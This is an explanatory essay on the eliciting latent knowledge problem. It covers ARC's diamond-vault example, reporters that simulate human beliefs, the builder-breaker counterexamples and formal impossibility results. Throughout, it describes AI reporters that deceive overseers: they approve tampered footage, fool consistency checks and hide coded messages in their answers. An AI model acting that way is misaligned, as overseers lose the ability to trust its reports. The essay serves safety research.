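# Whether any strategy for eliciting latent knowledge survives worst-case analysis

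## What the problem is and what counts as surviving worst-case analysis

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it knows, including things its overseers cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making powerful AI systems safe, posed the problem in December 2021. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) seek a training method that works however training shapes the system's internals. "Latent" means hidden from the person asking. The AI may observe the fact directly or may have to infer it, as Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make explicit in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

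### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is a vault with a diamond in it. The vault has many sensors and actuators, which combine in ways too complicated for the owner to manage, so an AI system operates them. The owner can watch the inside of the vault through a camera.

The core of the system is a trained model called the predictor. It takes in camera footage and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the system takes those actions. People judge how good the forecast footage looks, and another model learns to predict their judgments. The system then searches through many action sequences, and the vault carries out one whose forecast footage scores well. Nobody has to understand the actions, because people judge only the footage.

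Footage of a diamond on its pedestal scores well however it was produced. An action sequence can produce it by stopping the thief, but also by replacing the stolen diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. Nothing in the search favors sequences that protect the diamond, so it will select the deceptive ones if they are easier to find or produce the footage more reliably.

Christiano and colleagues agree that it would be sensible for the owner to install more cameras, but they don't want to depend on this. Whether it works is at best an empirical question, and the owner would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own security system. They count a human guard who walks in to look as another sensor. In their worst case, the system incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report.

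If a plan covers the lens with a picture, the predictor can forecast the resulting footage correctly only if something in its computation reflects the picture. In that sense, the predictor already "knows" about the tampering. If the owner could ask it "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an honest answer, they could reject every plan where the answer was no, without understanding how the tampering worked. A question about a diamond is also much easier to pose than one about what an AI is trying to do or whether it is lying.

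### Two reporters and one theft

The reporter is the component that answers such questions. In ARC's set-up it is a second output "head" on the predictor's network, and it shares the part of the computation that infers what is happening. The obvious way to train it is to have people label episodes in which a weak AI runs the vault, because they can follow everything that happens in them. Training then adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels. The hope is that it will also answer honestly in cases that nobody could have labelled.

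To show how this can go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the humans reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities describing how. The predictor takes the first part of the video and the actions as given, infers all the other variables, and reads off the footage to come. Its variables may differ from the ones people use. It might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values like "inside the vault" and "in the robber's pack".

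In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language retelling by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. Suppose that during training the photograph goes on crooked, and the people labeling the episode can see its edge. Asked whether the diamond is still in the vault, they correctly answer no. Training might produce a reporter called the *direct translator*, which uses the predictor's variables to look up what is at each point in space, finds no diamond inside the vault, converts that into the human's vocabulary and answers no. Training might also produce the *human simulator*, which ignores those variables and computes what a person would conclude from the actions and the footage alone. A person would notice the crooked edge, so the human simulator also answers no.

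After training, the search finds a plan in which the photograph fits the lens perfectly. The predictor represents the photograph and the empty pedestal as before, and the direct translator still answers no. The human simulator computes what a person would believe on seeing an intact diamond, and answers yes. The owner approves the plan, and the system again gains from tampering.

Nobody could have detected this from the training results. The two reporters gave the same answers on every labeled episode, so they had the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Gradient descent, the procedure that reduces it, could have produced either reporter. Mistaken labels make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces the labelers' mistakes and so scores *better* than the honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues mostly set that difficulty aside and assume error-free labels,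 since the problem looks hard enough without it.

The problem does not depend on the vault example. Friedl and colleagues describe a model trained to say whether pieces of code are correct, with labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say about it. These predictions differ only on code whose faults the engineer would miss. They call a model that predicts what the engineer would say an *evaluation simulator*, because the judge need not be a person. ARC's original pair of terms is still in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training language models under varying qualities of oversight, uses them to introduce the problem.

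ELK requires only that the reporter be honest, so its answers can be false. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable. If a thief fools the predictor too, the direct translator will report that the diamond is safe, and this does not count as a failure.

### What a solution has to deliver

ARC's problem statement starts from an "unaligned benchmark", which consists of a model *M*, a loss *L*, and an optimization procedure that trains *M* to make *L* small without regard to honesty. A solution must include a modified model *M*⁺, which does everything *M* did and can also answer a question *Q* in ordinary language, and a way to train it with a similar amount of computation. The trained *M*⁺ must run in about the same time as *M* and, when it isn't asked anything, have about the same loss, *L*(*M*⁺) ≈ *L*(*M*). When asked *Q*, it must not give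 an answer *A* that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another answer *A′*.

The limits on computation and performance make up the demand for *competitiveness*. Christiano and colleagues worry that if honest systems cost much more than dishonest ones, somebody will deploy the dishonest ones. They want the extra computation to be small, and ideally to grow more slowly than the computation the benchmark uses. Without this limit, an owner with an unlimited budget might train AI assistants to explain whatever the predictor had learned, for as long as it took. But learning to explain can take far more computation than learning to predict. They compare a future network that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does, and think it very plausible that the explaining network would take much more computation to train.

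Christiano and colleagues do not formally define "knows" in the problem statement and instead offer signs of knowledge. The question should concern something in the world with observable effects that people roughly understand. The model should be able to predict how people talk about that thing. The most telling sign is that some feature of the model's computation tracks the thing, and that this tracking helps explain the model's low loss. The photograph theft shows all of these signs, since a predictor with no trace of the photograph in its computation would get the footage wrong. They leave disputed cases to human judgment, which they admit is unsatisfying, but they argue that the proposals they had examined failed so plainly that nobody needed a definition to see it.

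*Narrow ELK* covers only questions that already mean something to the asker and whose right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who knew what had happened. For example, someone might ask whether this is the same chair as a minute ago. If the chair has just been standing there, even an AI that represents the world as shifting physical fields should say yes. If somebody replaced it with a carefully matched copy, "nothing has happened to it" is false, whatever philosophers think about identity over time. Narrow ELK also lets the reporter leave a lot unreported. If tiny machines in Bob's neurons make him say "7" when someone asks him for a random number, the reporter may attribute his answer to chance, because the human had no better account of where random numbers come from. But if the machines supply his answer that Paris is the capital of France, the reporter must not say that he answered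 from what he learned at school.

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that solving this narrow version of the problem is enough, though it can look too modest to be useful. Their argument, which they acknowledge is a sketch, is that people who know they are really safe, and don't just look safe on camera, can leave the harder questions to their wiser future selves.

Narrow ELK is difficult because of *ontology mismatch*, a difference between the concepts a model uses and those people use. The diamond's coordinates were a mild case, because anyone could write the conversion down. A predictor that works with atoms would need a longer conversion, since people think in solid objects. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which parts of the model's computation correspond to nothing a person would recognize as a concept. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the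 Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s announcement of a contest for solutions, describes the hard case as one where the predictor represents features of reality that people, even with AI help, could not come to understand within the available computing budget, though they might well understand them eventually. *ARC's first technical report*, which introduced the problem to the public, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether this made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty, with much of the rest coming from predictors that themselves do learning or optimization internally.

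### The builder-breaker method

ARC tests proposals by playing a game on paper. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker replies with a test case that specifies how the predictor works inside and how the humans reach their answers. The builder says what the desired reporter would do in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training might find instead. The builder can then ask for details and try to show that the case is inconsistent or that training would find the good reporter after all. If the builder succeeds, the breaker needs a new case; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. The photograph theft was one round of this game, in which the breaker defeated the strategy of training on easy questions.

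A breaker wins only with a *counterexample*, and that takes more than a wrong answer. The breaker has to make three things plausible:

- The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the terms involved.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with it qualifies. Replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years does not, because people could argue about whether that is theft.
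- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The clearest sign is a model that correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while the reporter denies that the event took place.

The builder can't dismiss a counterexample because it is unlikely. For example, Christiano and colleagues require a strategy to work even if the network reasons with one large Bayes net. They don't believe real networks reason this way, but the case is logically and physically possible. They set this standard because they fear that a method adequate for human-level systems would fail soon afterwards, with no time to find another.

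The breaker can't assume just anything. A reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it outputs "banana", fits all the training data from other years. Christiano and colleagues ignore such reporters because they expect ordinary regularization (pressure in training toward simpler solutions) to exclude them. Their worst case therefore covers a very wide range of ways the predictor might work, but a narrower range of reporters that training might produce.

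A strategy *survives* when people who try hard to break it can't describe a case in which it fails. ARC hoped for a strategy that seemed to work on paper and was ready for experiments, or failing that, for a single test case that broke every proposed strategy and undermined the intuition that ELK ought to be possible. Survival is provisional, because there may be a counterexample that nobody has imagined yet. When a strategy fails, anyone can inspect the particular case that broke it.

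### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who says that ELK fails in the worst case could mean several things.

They could mean that *nobody knows a method that works*. That was the position of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) when it announced the contest in early 2022. It could describe a defeating case for every strategy it had thought of. A proposal could win a prize just by forcing the breaker to come up with a new counterexample. ARC received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes, and reported the main families of proposals with counterexamples to them. Most of the proposals explored approaches ARC had already considered. The counterexamples on paper, discussed next, bear on this claim, which is about the search so far and would become false if someone found a strategy that works.

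They could mean that no method can work. A list of failed proposals, however long, doesn't establish that, because it leaves out the strategies nobody has thought of. Christiano and colleagues did not claim it. At the end of their own list of failures, they found it unclear "whether there is any fundamental difficulty at all", and Christiano gave roughly even odds that a worst-case solution exists.

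Or they could mean that *no method can be certain to work*. Friedl and colleagues prove a result of this kind for training that depends only on feedback about the system's behavior. Even with flawless feedback, such training may produce an evaluation simulator if the evaluator would err somewhere outside the training cases and the training process does not favor some equally capable systems over others. The theorem does not rule out a training process that favors honesty and produces an honest system every time. The arguments about simplicity and generalization are about whether real training does favor honesty. The proof also assumes there is no ontology mismatch, so the difficulty it identifies in ELK arises even without the feature that worried ARC most.

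Finally, they could mean that *no method will work in practice*, on the systems people actually build. ARC wrote in its contest announcement that the bad cases "may or may not come up in practice". A strategy that fails on a gigantic Bayes net might work well on every network anyone ever trains. The evidence for or against this practical claim comes from experiments on trained models, including those in public use. These experiments are much weaker evidence about whether a worst-case solution exists, since a method that succeeds on the models tested might still fail on a model that works differently inside.

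## What the counterexamples on paper show

The evidence that nobody knows a worst-case method consists of rounds of the builder-breaker game. Christiano and colleagues played the rounds in the table below. Each row covers a family of proposals, because their breaker tries to defeat a whole family at once and asks the builder for details only if that is difficult. They let the builder assume error-free labels and honest AI assistants.

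Better data and AI assistance both change the answers the reporter learns from. The other five families add a penalty to the reporter's loss. Since the direct translator and the human simulator otherwise have the same loss, training should settle on whichever has the smaller penalty.

| Proposal | Case that defeats it | What that case assumes |
|---|---|---|
| **Better training data:** a person runs the vault, tries to fool other people, and labels the result | The reporter simulates someone who checks for every trick a person could think of | Some tampering exploits facts that people don't know |
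| **AI help for human understanding:** assistants do research and teach the labelers | The reporter simulates the best-informed person the computing budget can produce | Gradient descent can learn some things with less computation than people need to understand them |
| **Penalty on complexity** | The translator takes more parameters to specify than the simulator | The predictor's model can grow without limit while the human's stays the same size |
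| **Penalty on computation time** | The translator has to read so much of the predictor that simulation is faster | Human concepts depend on a fixed fraction of the predictor, and no training question forces the simulator into hard inference |
| **Penalty on use of late-computed variables** | The reporter answers as soon as it can tell what people will believe | The predictor sometimes settles what people will believe before it settles what is true |
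| **Penalty on working with many predictors** | The simulator checks which predictor it is attached to, and talks nonsense if it is the wrong one | The predictor is huge but has a short description |
| **Penalty on inconsistency across inputs** | The reporter adjusts a false story until it passes the checks | Such a story exists, and finding it costs less than translating |

### A stronger simulator for each improvement in the data

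The builder can beat the simplest human simulator by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to deceive the people watching, and then write the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person might think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan on number 9. Someone watching thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that all is well, so a reporter that simulates the watcher gets this episode wrong.

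But training could just as well produce a reporter that simulates a more patient watcher who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter misses the operator's trick only when the predictor has missed it too, and then the direct translator also gives the wrong answer, so the new labels no longer favor the direct translator. The reporter fails later, when the system finds an attack that nobody would know to look for. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that uses an obscure fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory in situations that look innocent to people.

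The builder can then have AI assistants teach people about transistors and whatever else the assistants can discover. In the counterexample, the reporter then simulates the people who have been taught. This counterexample depends on the demand for competitiveness, because if people could learn everything the predictor knew with few resources, a reporter simulating them would miss nothing. Christiano and colleagues allow that a builder might find a good argument that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can.

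The most ambitious proposal of this kind is *imitative generalization*. It searches for the change to people's model of the world that would let them predict the footage best, and they adopt that change instead of waiting to discover a better model themselves. This might close the gap, but the best model may have no variable for diamonds or robbers, so a person who adopted it could predict the footage and still be unable to say where the diamond was.

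Christiano and colleagues don't think this settles the matter. They compare the situation to aliens giving us the code of a simulation in which we live. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover that code by research, but perhaps only a few years to work out which parts of the running program were people and furniture. Christiano and colleagues couldn't, however, describe how to recognize the right match for an arbitrary model. Without such a description, a search for a match might again find a human simulator.

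Contestants ran into the same difficulty. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes proposals to train the reporter on labels from increasingly careful judges, *H*(1) to *H*(*N*), in the hope that it will extrapolate to the truth. It may instead extrapolate to some *H*(*M*), a judge better than any in training who still misses some tampering. The builder can tag each label with its judge's number, so that no single judge fits all the data. But the reporter may then learn how the labels for each number were produced, and nobody knows what it will do with a number that no real judge had.

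The Alignment Research Center (ARC) concedes that a simulator of people with the best possible AI assistance might be too slow or complex for training to prefer it, or might answer every question correctly. The builder would have to show that one of these is true. ARC told contestants in its announcement that it suspected better data would probably not be enough and that the training loss would have to depend on the model's internal structure.

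### Extra sensors and new experiments

*Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to the original report, examines sensors more closely. One proposal is to install a second set of sensors, leave them out of the predictor's task, and show their readings only to the people writing the labels. But a stronger simulator can predict those readings too. The AI may detect the sensors or guess where they are from the owner's past behavior, and where it is unsure, it can predict what such a sensor would show.

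The builder could go further and train a model to predict any sensor's reading from its description, then ask about many sensors that nobody installed. But all the training examples concern real sensors. If the model has information that a sensor doesn't exist, it may treat the description as a sign that something odd has happened to the dataset. Even a correct answer might not help, because if the system finds sensors and tampers with them, an extra sensor would have given a tampered reading too.

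Another proposal is to investigate afterwards. A second AI might help the owner build an X-ray machine that shows the vault is empty. But if the system has disconnected the camera and controls from the world, there may be no sequence of actions that would reveal the truth. And an AI rewarded for exposing tampering could propose an experiment that itself involves tampering, which would produce alarming evidence even in a vault where nothing had happened.

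Real tampering can take more steps to expose than fresh tampering takes to carry out. ARC illustrates this with an invented rule, under which 10*N* + 100 steps of tampering take *N* steps to undo. Tampering for 200 steps takes 10 to undo, so a short experiment exposes it. Tampering for 1,100 steps takes 100 to undo, which is as long as the shortest fresh tampering the rule allows. With more tampering than that, a compromised vault looks safer than an untouched one.

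The follow-up also considers detecting hidden tampering by its resemblance to tampering that people can see. The breaker describes an AI that first commits to a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of its next 50,000 actions and installs a device that cuts its power if it departs from them. If someone changes one action to make the tampering visible, the device cuts the power and no tampering happens. ARC claims only that such failures are possible and does not estimate how likely they are.

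### Translation costs grow with the predictor

Penalties on complexity and computation time probably favor the direct translator over the human simulator when the predictor is small. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason and run it for every question, while the translator only has to look things up in the predictor. The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. Translation then becomes more complex and slower while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the penalties can end up favoring the simulator.

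Some invented numbers show where the balance tips. Suppose simulating a person costs 10⁹ steps per question, whatever the size of the predictor. Suppose an honest answer requires reading one predictor node in a thousand, at one step per node. With *N* nodes, translation costs *N*/1000 steps, so it is cheaper only while

*N*/1000 < 10⁹, that is, while *N* < 10¹².

At 10¹⁰ nodes, translation takes 10⁷ steps, a hundredth of the 10⁹ that simulation takes. At 10¹³ nodes, it takes 10¹⁰ steps, ten times as many as simulation, so a penalty on computation now favors the dishonest reporter. Making translation more efficient only raises the number of nodes at which this happens. A translator that reads one node in a million still takes more steps than simulation above 10¹⁵ nodes.

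The builder can avoid the counterexample if the translator can answer from a fixed number of nodes, say a million, however large the predictor becomes. The Alignment Research Center excludes this case in its contest rules by assuming that each human concept depends on a constant fraction of the predictor.

Christiano and colleagues give their most precise version of the case in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbors, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The predictor represents the world as cells. The people see only the number of live cells in large blocks, and they think in terms of objects, such as a thing that drifts diagonally. To tell whether such an object is present, the translator must store its full pattern of cells and check every one. The stored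 pattern and the amount of checking both grow in proportion to the number of cells in the object.

The simulator needs the human rules for how objects behave, and Christiano and colleagues argue that these rules grow more slowly than the objects do. To compare running times, they also assume that people in a world of larger objects would see correspondingly coarser counts. They conclude only that translation could become the more demanding option. They also consider a predictor that models the world as molecules, then atoms, then fields, but acknowledge that it could not keep getting more complex forever because the physical world is finite. Whether such artificial worlds should count against a method is a separate question.

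The calculation above also assumes that the simulator uses a fixed amount of computation, which is the point about computation penalties that Christiano and colleagues were least sure of. Working out what the evidence implies as well as possible can take the simulator a lot of computation, whereas the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. So the builder might look for training questions that are hard to answer by human reasoning but easy to answer with access to the predictor. Encrypted messages won't work, because the predictor might be unable to decrypt them too. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that some clever dataset would give the translator a large enough advantage, and they left the question for further research.

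The penalty on working with many predictors is meant to make the translator's length an advantage. A translator works only with a predictor that stores its concepts in the expected places, so a description of the translator also contains a lot of information about the predictor. The human simulator only needs to find the video, so it works with any predictor that stores video in the same way. The breaker responds with a simulator that has memorized its own predictor, makes a spot check before each answer, and gives nonsense answers if the check fails. This simulator works with only one predictor, so it avoids the penalty.

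The memorizing makes the cheating reporter longer, but perhaps not by much. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the human's model takes 5 million bits to specify, the predictor 1 million and the translation 50 million. The cheating reporter then needs about 6 million bits, far fewer than the honest one. Even an enormous predictor can have a short description, just as the Game of Life has only three rules but an unlimited grid. Christiano and colleagues point out that a good predictor also has to specify what the world is like to begin with, including everything it knows about human psychology, and that can't be short. They doubt that this saves the proposal, because the simulator captures the human part just as well, but they write that the question "isn't completely settled".

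In one family of contest proposals, the builder trains a series of gradually more powerful predictors and penalizes only the *change* from each reporter to the next. The first predictor is simple enough that honest reporting is easy, and each later change to the honest reporter should be smaller than a switch to simulation. The Alignment Research Center connects this with a common view among machine-learning researchers that systems honest early in training will stay honest. Its counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, very different way of predicting, as if it had modeled cells and then began modeling moving objects as well. The new way can start with almost no influence on the forecasts, but an honest reporter needs a complete new translation for it at once, and adding a simulator for that part may be a smaller change.

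### Passing the check without being honest

For the remaining penalties, the breaker describes a reporter that satisfies the builder's test but defeats its purpose. One of these is the penalty on late-computed variables. If the predictor works through events in order, it computes whether a theft occurs before it computes whether some later clue, such as a fake screen tearing, will reveal it. The translator can answer after the first step, while the simulator needs the second. Penalizing the computation behind each variable should therefore favor the translator.

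It also rewards answering early. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it finds that the diamond will be safe *or* that people will believe it is. Suppose a robber rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor may not yet have worked out whether the theft will happen, but it is clear that nobody will notice one, so the reporter stops there and answers that the diamond is safe.

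Consistency checks are harder to defeat. Christiano and colleagues describe a case in which a harmless-looking action, X, is a first step towards hacking the camera. When X occurs, the predictor assigns a 49% probability to tampering and 1% to a successful defense, while people would assign 1% to each. The predictor therefore gives the diamond about a 50% chance of looking safe, where people would give it 2%.

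The human simulator explains the predictor's footage as a person would. When the diamond looks safe, tampering and a successful defense seem equally good explanations, so across all the cases it reports each about 25% of the time. It reports both together only 0.5% of the time, although unrelated events at those rates would coincide in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports them 49% and 1% of the time, and both together about 0.5% of the time, as expected for unrelated events. A penalty for reporting both together less often than expected by chance would therefore count against the simulator.

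A cheating reporter could start from the simulator's answers, look for places where the check tests for such a pattern, and shift its answers the other way. To choose the direction, it has to identify where people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the enormous predictor several times. Christiano and colleagues suggest it might use an intermediate model instead. If the predictor were 10¹² times the size of the human's model, a model only twice the size of the human's might reveal the human errors with a tiny fraction of the computation. They don't show that such a model would always be available.

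They also offer a more general argument. Some false story probably passes any set of consistency checks. Otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth, whereas people also rely on a preference for simple theories. But they call the whole argument "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some consistency check would give honesty a large computational advantage. This verdict is the weakest in the table. The builder also has an unsolved problem, since the human model contains errors and the cheating reporter might look *more* consistent than the honest one.

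The contest produced more elaborate checks, along with counterexamples in which a reporter fools them. Many entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A reporter can do well at this by hiding a code in its phrasing. If the builder allows only short, consistent answers, the reporter can hide the code in its choice among stories that people would find equally plausible. These stories can differ in details about the far side of the moon, and also in whether there was any tampering. The Alignment Research Center wasn't sure this was possible with a feasible amount of computation, and it awarded prizes to proposals whose counterexamples depended on assuming that a reporter could do it.

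Abram Demski's prize-winning entry proposes altering the predictor's state just enough to change one of the reporter's answers, rerunning the computation that follows, and asking people whether the other answers still make sense. In ARC's counterexample, the reporter checks one fixed part of that state for a message about what to pretend is true. The smallest alteration is then to write such a message there, and the reporter gives the answers a person would give if they believed the message.

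### Proposals without a counterexample

ARC doubted some of its published counterexamples to the prize-winning strategies. One strategy was to compress the predictor's state until it could still be used to answer questions but not to forecast what people would believe. ARC replied that the best compressor might itself use human simulation. The most naive version would list every possible world, and ARC said it wasn't clear that any feasible computation could compress the state this way.

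An appendix to the original report covers the approaches Christiano and colleagues found most promising, none of which has a clear counterexample. One is to let the reporter cheat but try to make it learn honest translation along the way. The reporter that answers early already does part of this, since it looks for both the truth and what people will believe. If the reporter learned the translation and the shortcuts as separate pieces, people could discard the shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues gave less than even odds that the penalties could be improved enough for this to work.

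Another approach would shorten the translator by specifying a concept through a few facts. For example, the builder could search the predictor for whatever fits the description of diamonds as rare, hard, sparkly and from the earth's mantle. The builder would still need a way to exclude human simulators from the search, and it isn't clear that one exists.

Christiano and colleagues' favorite approach was to ask *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. The translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's picture of the world is, whereas the simulator's are consistent because it searched for a consistent story. ARC's later research on heuristic explanations takes up this idea. In 2021 the approach had no definition of a "reason", and Christiano and colleagues called it pretty vague. That weakens the evidence from its survival, since a breaker can't describe how a method fails until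 someone has specified it.

### How much a list of failures proves

The 197 contest entries overlapped more than the Alignment Research Center expected, so they don't amount to 197 independent attempts. The center had also written before the contest that it had explored only a small fraction of the possible strategies. The record is therefore good evidence only about a few natural ideas. For instance, someone who now proposes better labels has to explain why training wouldn't produce a simulator of the better labeler.

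The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) rules also limit what the builder's losses can prove. In its follow-up on sensors, ARC puts the burden of proof on the builder to show that a worrying case is impossible. The builder would therefore keep losing if no method existed, if one existed that nobody had thought of, or if some of the breaker's cases contained a contradiction that nobody had spotted.

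A combination of methods might also work even if each fails alone, since a case that defeats one penalty may not defeat two together. To rule this out, the breaker needs a single world with all the awkward features at once. Part of such a world exists on paper, since a predictor that is both enormous and simple to describe defeats the complexity penalty and the many-predictors penalty together. The Alignment Research Center's contest rules list the other features and let entrants argue that some of them are inconsistent with each other. A worked example with every feature would be stronger evidence than the whole table, but only against the methods tested on it. Showing that no method can work would require reasoning about every method of a certain kind at once, as Friedl and colleagues do for training that relies only on feedback about behavior.

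## What has been proved impossible

To prove something about a whole class of training strategies, Friedl and colleagues first had to define an honest answer, an agent, and a way of training an agent. They used *causal influence diagrams*, which are Bayes nets that mark which variables are the agent's decisions and which are the utility that scores the result. The diagram gives probabilities for every variable except the decisions. A *policy* gives the probability of each decision, given what the agent observes.

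In Friedl and colleagues' diagram for their code checker, *x* is the piece of code the agent sees, *Y* is whether the code is correct, and *D* is the agent's answer. *E* is the verdict of the engineer who evaluates the answer, and the utility *U* is 1 if *D* matches *E* and 0 otherwise. Changing the probabilities, for example by making subtle bugs more common, produces a new *distribution*. They define an agent as a rule that assigns a policy to every possible distribution. This definition covers what the agent would do in situations it never met in training, but not how it computes its answers.

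### When an honest answer is also true

Each situation needs two diagrams, one with the true probabilities *P* and one with the agent's beliefs *P*ᴬ. An answer *D* = *y* is truthful if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if the agent considers no other answer more probable:

*P*ᴬ(*Y* = *y* | *x*) ≥ *P*ᴬ(*Y* = *y′* | *x*) for every possible value *y′*.

So an agent that is 51% confident that the code is correct counts as honest if it answers "correct" without mentioning its doubts. Someone could instead ask for the agent's probability, but Friedl and colleagues point out that this would require a different definition of honesty.

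A person can honestly say something false because he lacks information or because he is mistaken about where his information came from. Suppose a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and he repeats one of their wrong calls. He believes the call, and no amount of skill would have helped him, because he lacked the information he needed. A second referee has linesmen who never make a mistake, but he overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes somebody has bribed them.

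Developers usually can't see an agent's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty directly, but on some questions they can reward true answers. By Theorem 4.1, if an agent's observations settle the question and the agent is capable enough, its best guess is always right, so its honest policies are exactly the truthful ones.

"Settles the question" means that for every *x* that can occur there is some *y* with *P*(*Y* = *y* | *x*) = 1. Friedl and colleagues call this being in a position to guess correctly, and prove it equivalent to being in a position to know. This condition excludes the trusting referee and any question on which the evidence leaves real doubt. They measure capability by *regret*, the expected utility an agent loses compared with the best policy. By the theorem, there is a threshold *δ*₀ such that an agent's best guess is always right if its regret stays below *δ*₀ under a wide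 range of changes to the environment.

The proof starts from a theorem that Richens and Everitt published in 2024, which shows that such an agent must have a nearly accurate causal model of its environment. If its regret is at most *δ*, each conditional probability in its model differs from the true one by at most a constant times *δ*. These errors add up over the variables that influence *Y*, but a fixed diagram has only so many of them. So there is some number *C* for which

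|*P*ᴬ(*Y* = *y* | *x*) − *P*(*Y* = *y* | *x*)| ≤ *Cδ*.

The true answer has probability 1, so the agent assigns it a probability of at least 1 − *Cδ* and assigns any other answer at most *Cδ*. Once *Cδ* is below one half, the true answer is the agent's best guess. If *C* were 20, regret below 0.025 would be enough.

The theorem holds for almost all diagrams that meet two conditions. The best policy must depend on the probabilities of the chance variables, and the agent's decision must not affect anything else that influences its utility. A code checker meets the second condition because its answer doesn't change the code, but a reporter rewarded for what people do after hearing its answers would violate it.

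### Two goals that fit the same training

Economists already know ways to make honesty the best strategy. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. But this incentive requires the seller to hand over the object every time. Friedl and colleagues point out that ELK is more demanding, because the agent must keep answering honestly after training, when nobody rewards its answers.

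In a *training strategy*, the developers choose a utility function that depends only on variables they can observe, and a procedure for sampling cases from a set *S* of training distributions. An algorithm then turns an initial agent and the sampled data into a trained agent. An agent is *robustly capable* on *S* if its policy is optimal for every distribution in *S*.

Suppose two utility functions, *U* and *U′*, have the same optimal policies throughout *S*, but on some distribution outside *S*, every policy that maximizes *U′* does very badly by *U*. By Lemma 1, a strategy that could output any agent that is robustly capable on *S* could output one that pursues *U′* outside *S*.

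The proof uses an agent that maximizes *U′* on every distribution. Within *S*, its policies are also optimal for *U*, so the strategy may output it. Outside *S*, it still maximizes *U′* and does very badly on *U*. The agent competently pursues the wrong goal, even though its model of the world may be perfectly accurate. Researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralization*.

Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma to honesty. Let *U* reward the answer that is most probable given *x*, and let *U′* reward the answer that matches the engineer's verdict *E*. If the engineer never errs on *S*, *U* and *U′* have the same optimal policies on *S*. If the engineer errs on some distribution outside *S*, there is code for which the truth is *y*₁ and the verdict is *y*₂. *U* gives 1 to *y*₁ and 0 to *y*₂, and *U′* does the reverse. By Lemma 1, a strategy that is *indifferent* between robustly capable agents may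 produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

Theorem 5.1 covers an engineer who makes mistakes during training that an agent could learn to predict. Formally, there is some *x* in training for which

argmax *P*(*E* = *y* | *x*) ≠ argmax *P*(*Y* = *y* | *x*),

where argmax picks out the most probable value of *y*. The best guess about the verdict then differs from the best guess about the code. Every robustly capable agent gives the wrong verdict in such a case, because only that answer earns the reward. And since a capable agent has an accurate model of the world, it doesn't believe what it says.

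An example with invented numbers shows how the theorems fit together. Suppose the honest agent always knows whether code is correct, and the simulator always knows what the engineer would say. After training, both are given 1,000 faulty pieces of code, and the engineer misses the faults in 30% of them.

| Code | Who scores the answers | Honest agent | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training pieces, all labels right | Engineer | 1,000 | 1,000 |
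| 1,000 training pieces, 20 labels predictably wrong | Engineer | 980 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 new pieces, all faulty | Someone who knows the truth | 1,000 | 700 |
| The same new pieces | Engineer | 700 | 1,000 |

The top row is the situation in Theorem 5.2, where both agents get the same score. The row below it is the situation in Theorem 5.1, where the honest agent scores 20 points lower than the simulator. This gap requires the engineer's 20 errors to follow a pattern, such as a type of bug that the engineer always overlooks. If the errors were random slips, the simulator couldn't predict them either, and the agents would tie at 980.

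The bottom row shows why more feedback of the same kind doesn't help. If the developers have the same engineer label the new code and add those labels to the training data, honesty goes from a tie to a 300-point penalty.

The proof of Theorem 5.1 establishes slightly less than the theorem states. Friedl and colleagues conclude that the agent *is* the evaluation simulator, but their argument covers only its answers in training. An agent could learn the engineer's 20 errors as exceptions and answer honestly about new code. The proof also infers accurate beliefs from capability using the reasoning behind Theorem 4.1, which requires low regret under a wide range of changes to the environment. Perfect scores on the training cases wouldn't guarantee that low regret, and an agent with a false model might sincerely believe the engineer's mistake.

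### How much past behavior reveals

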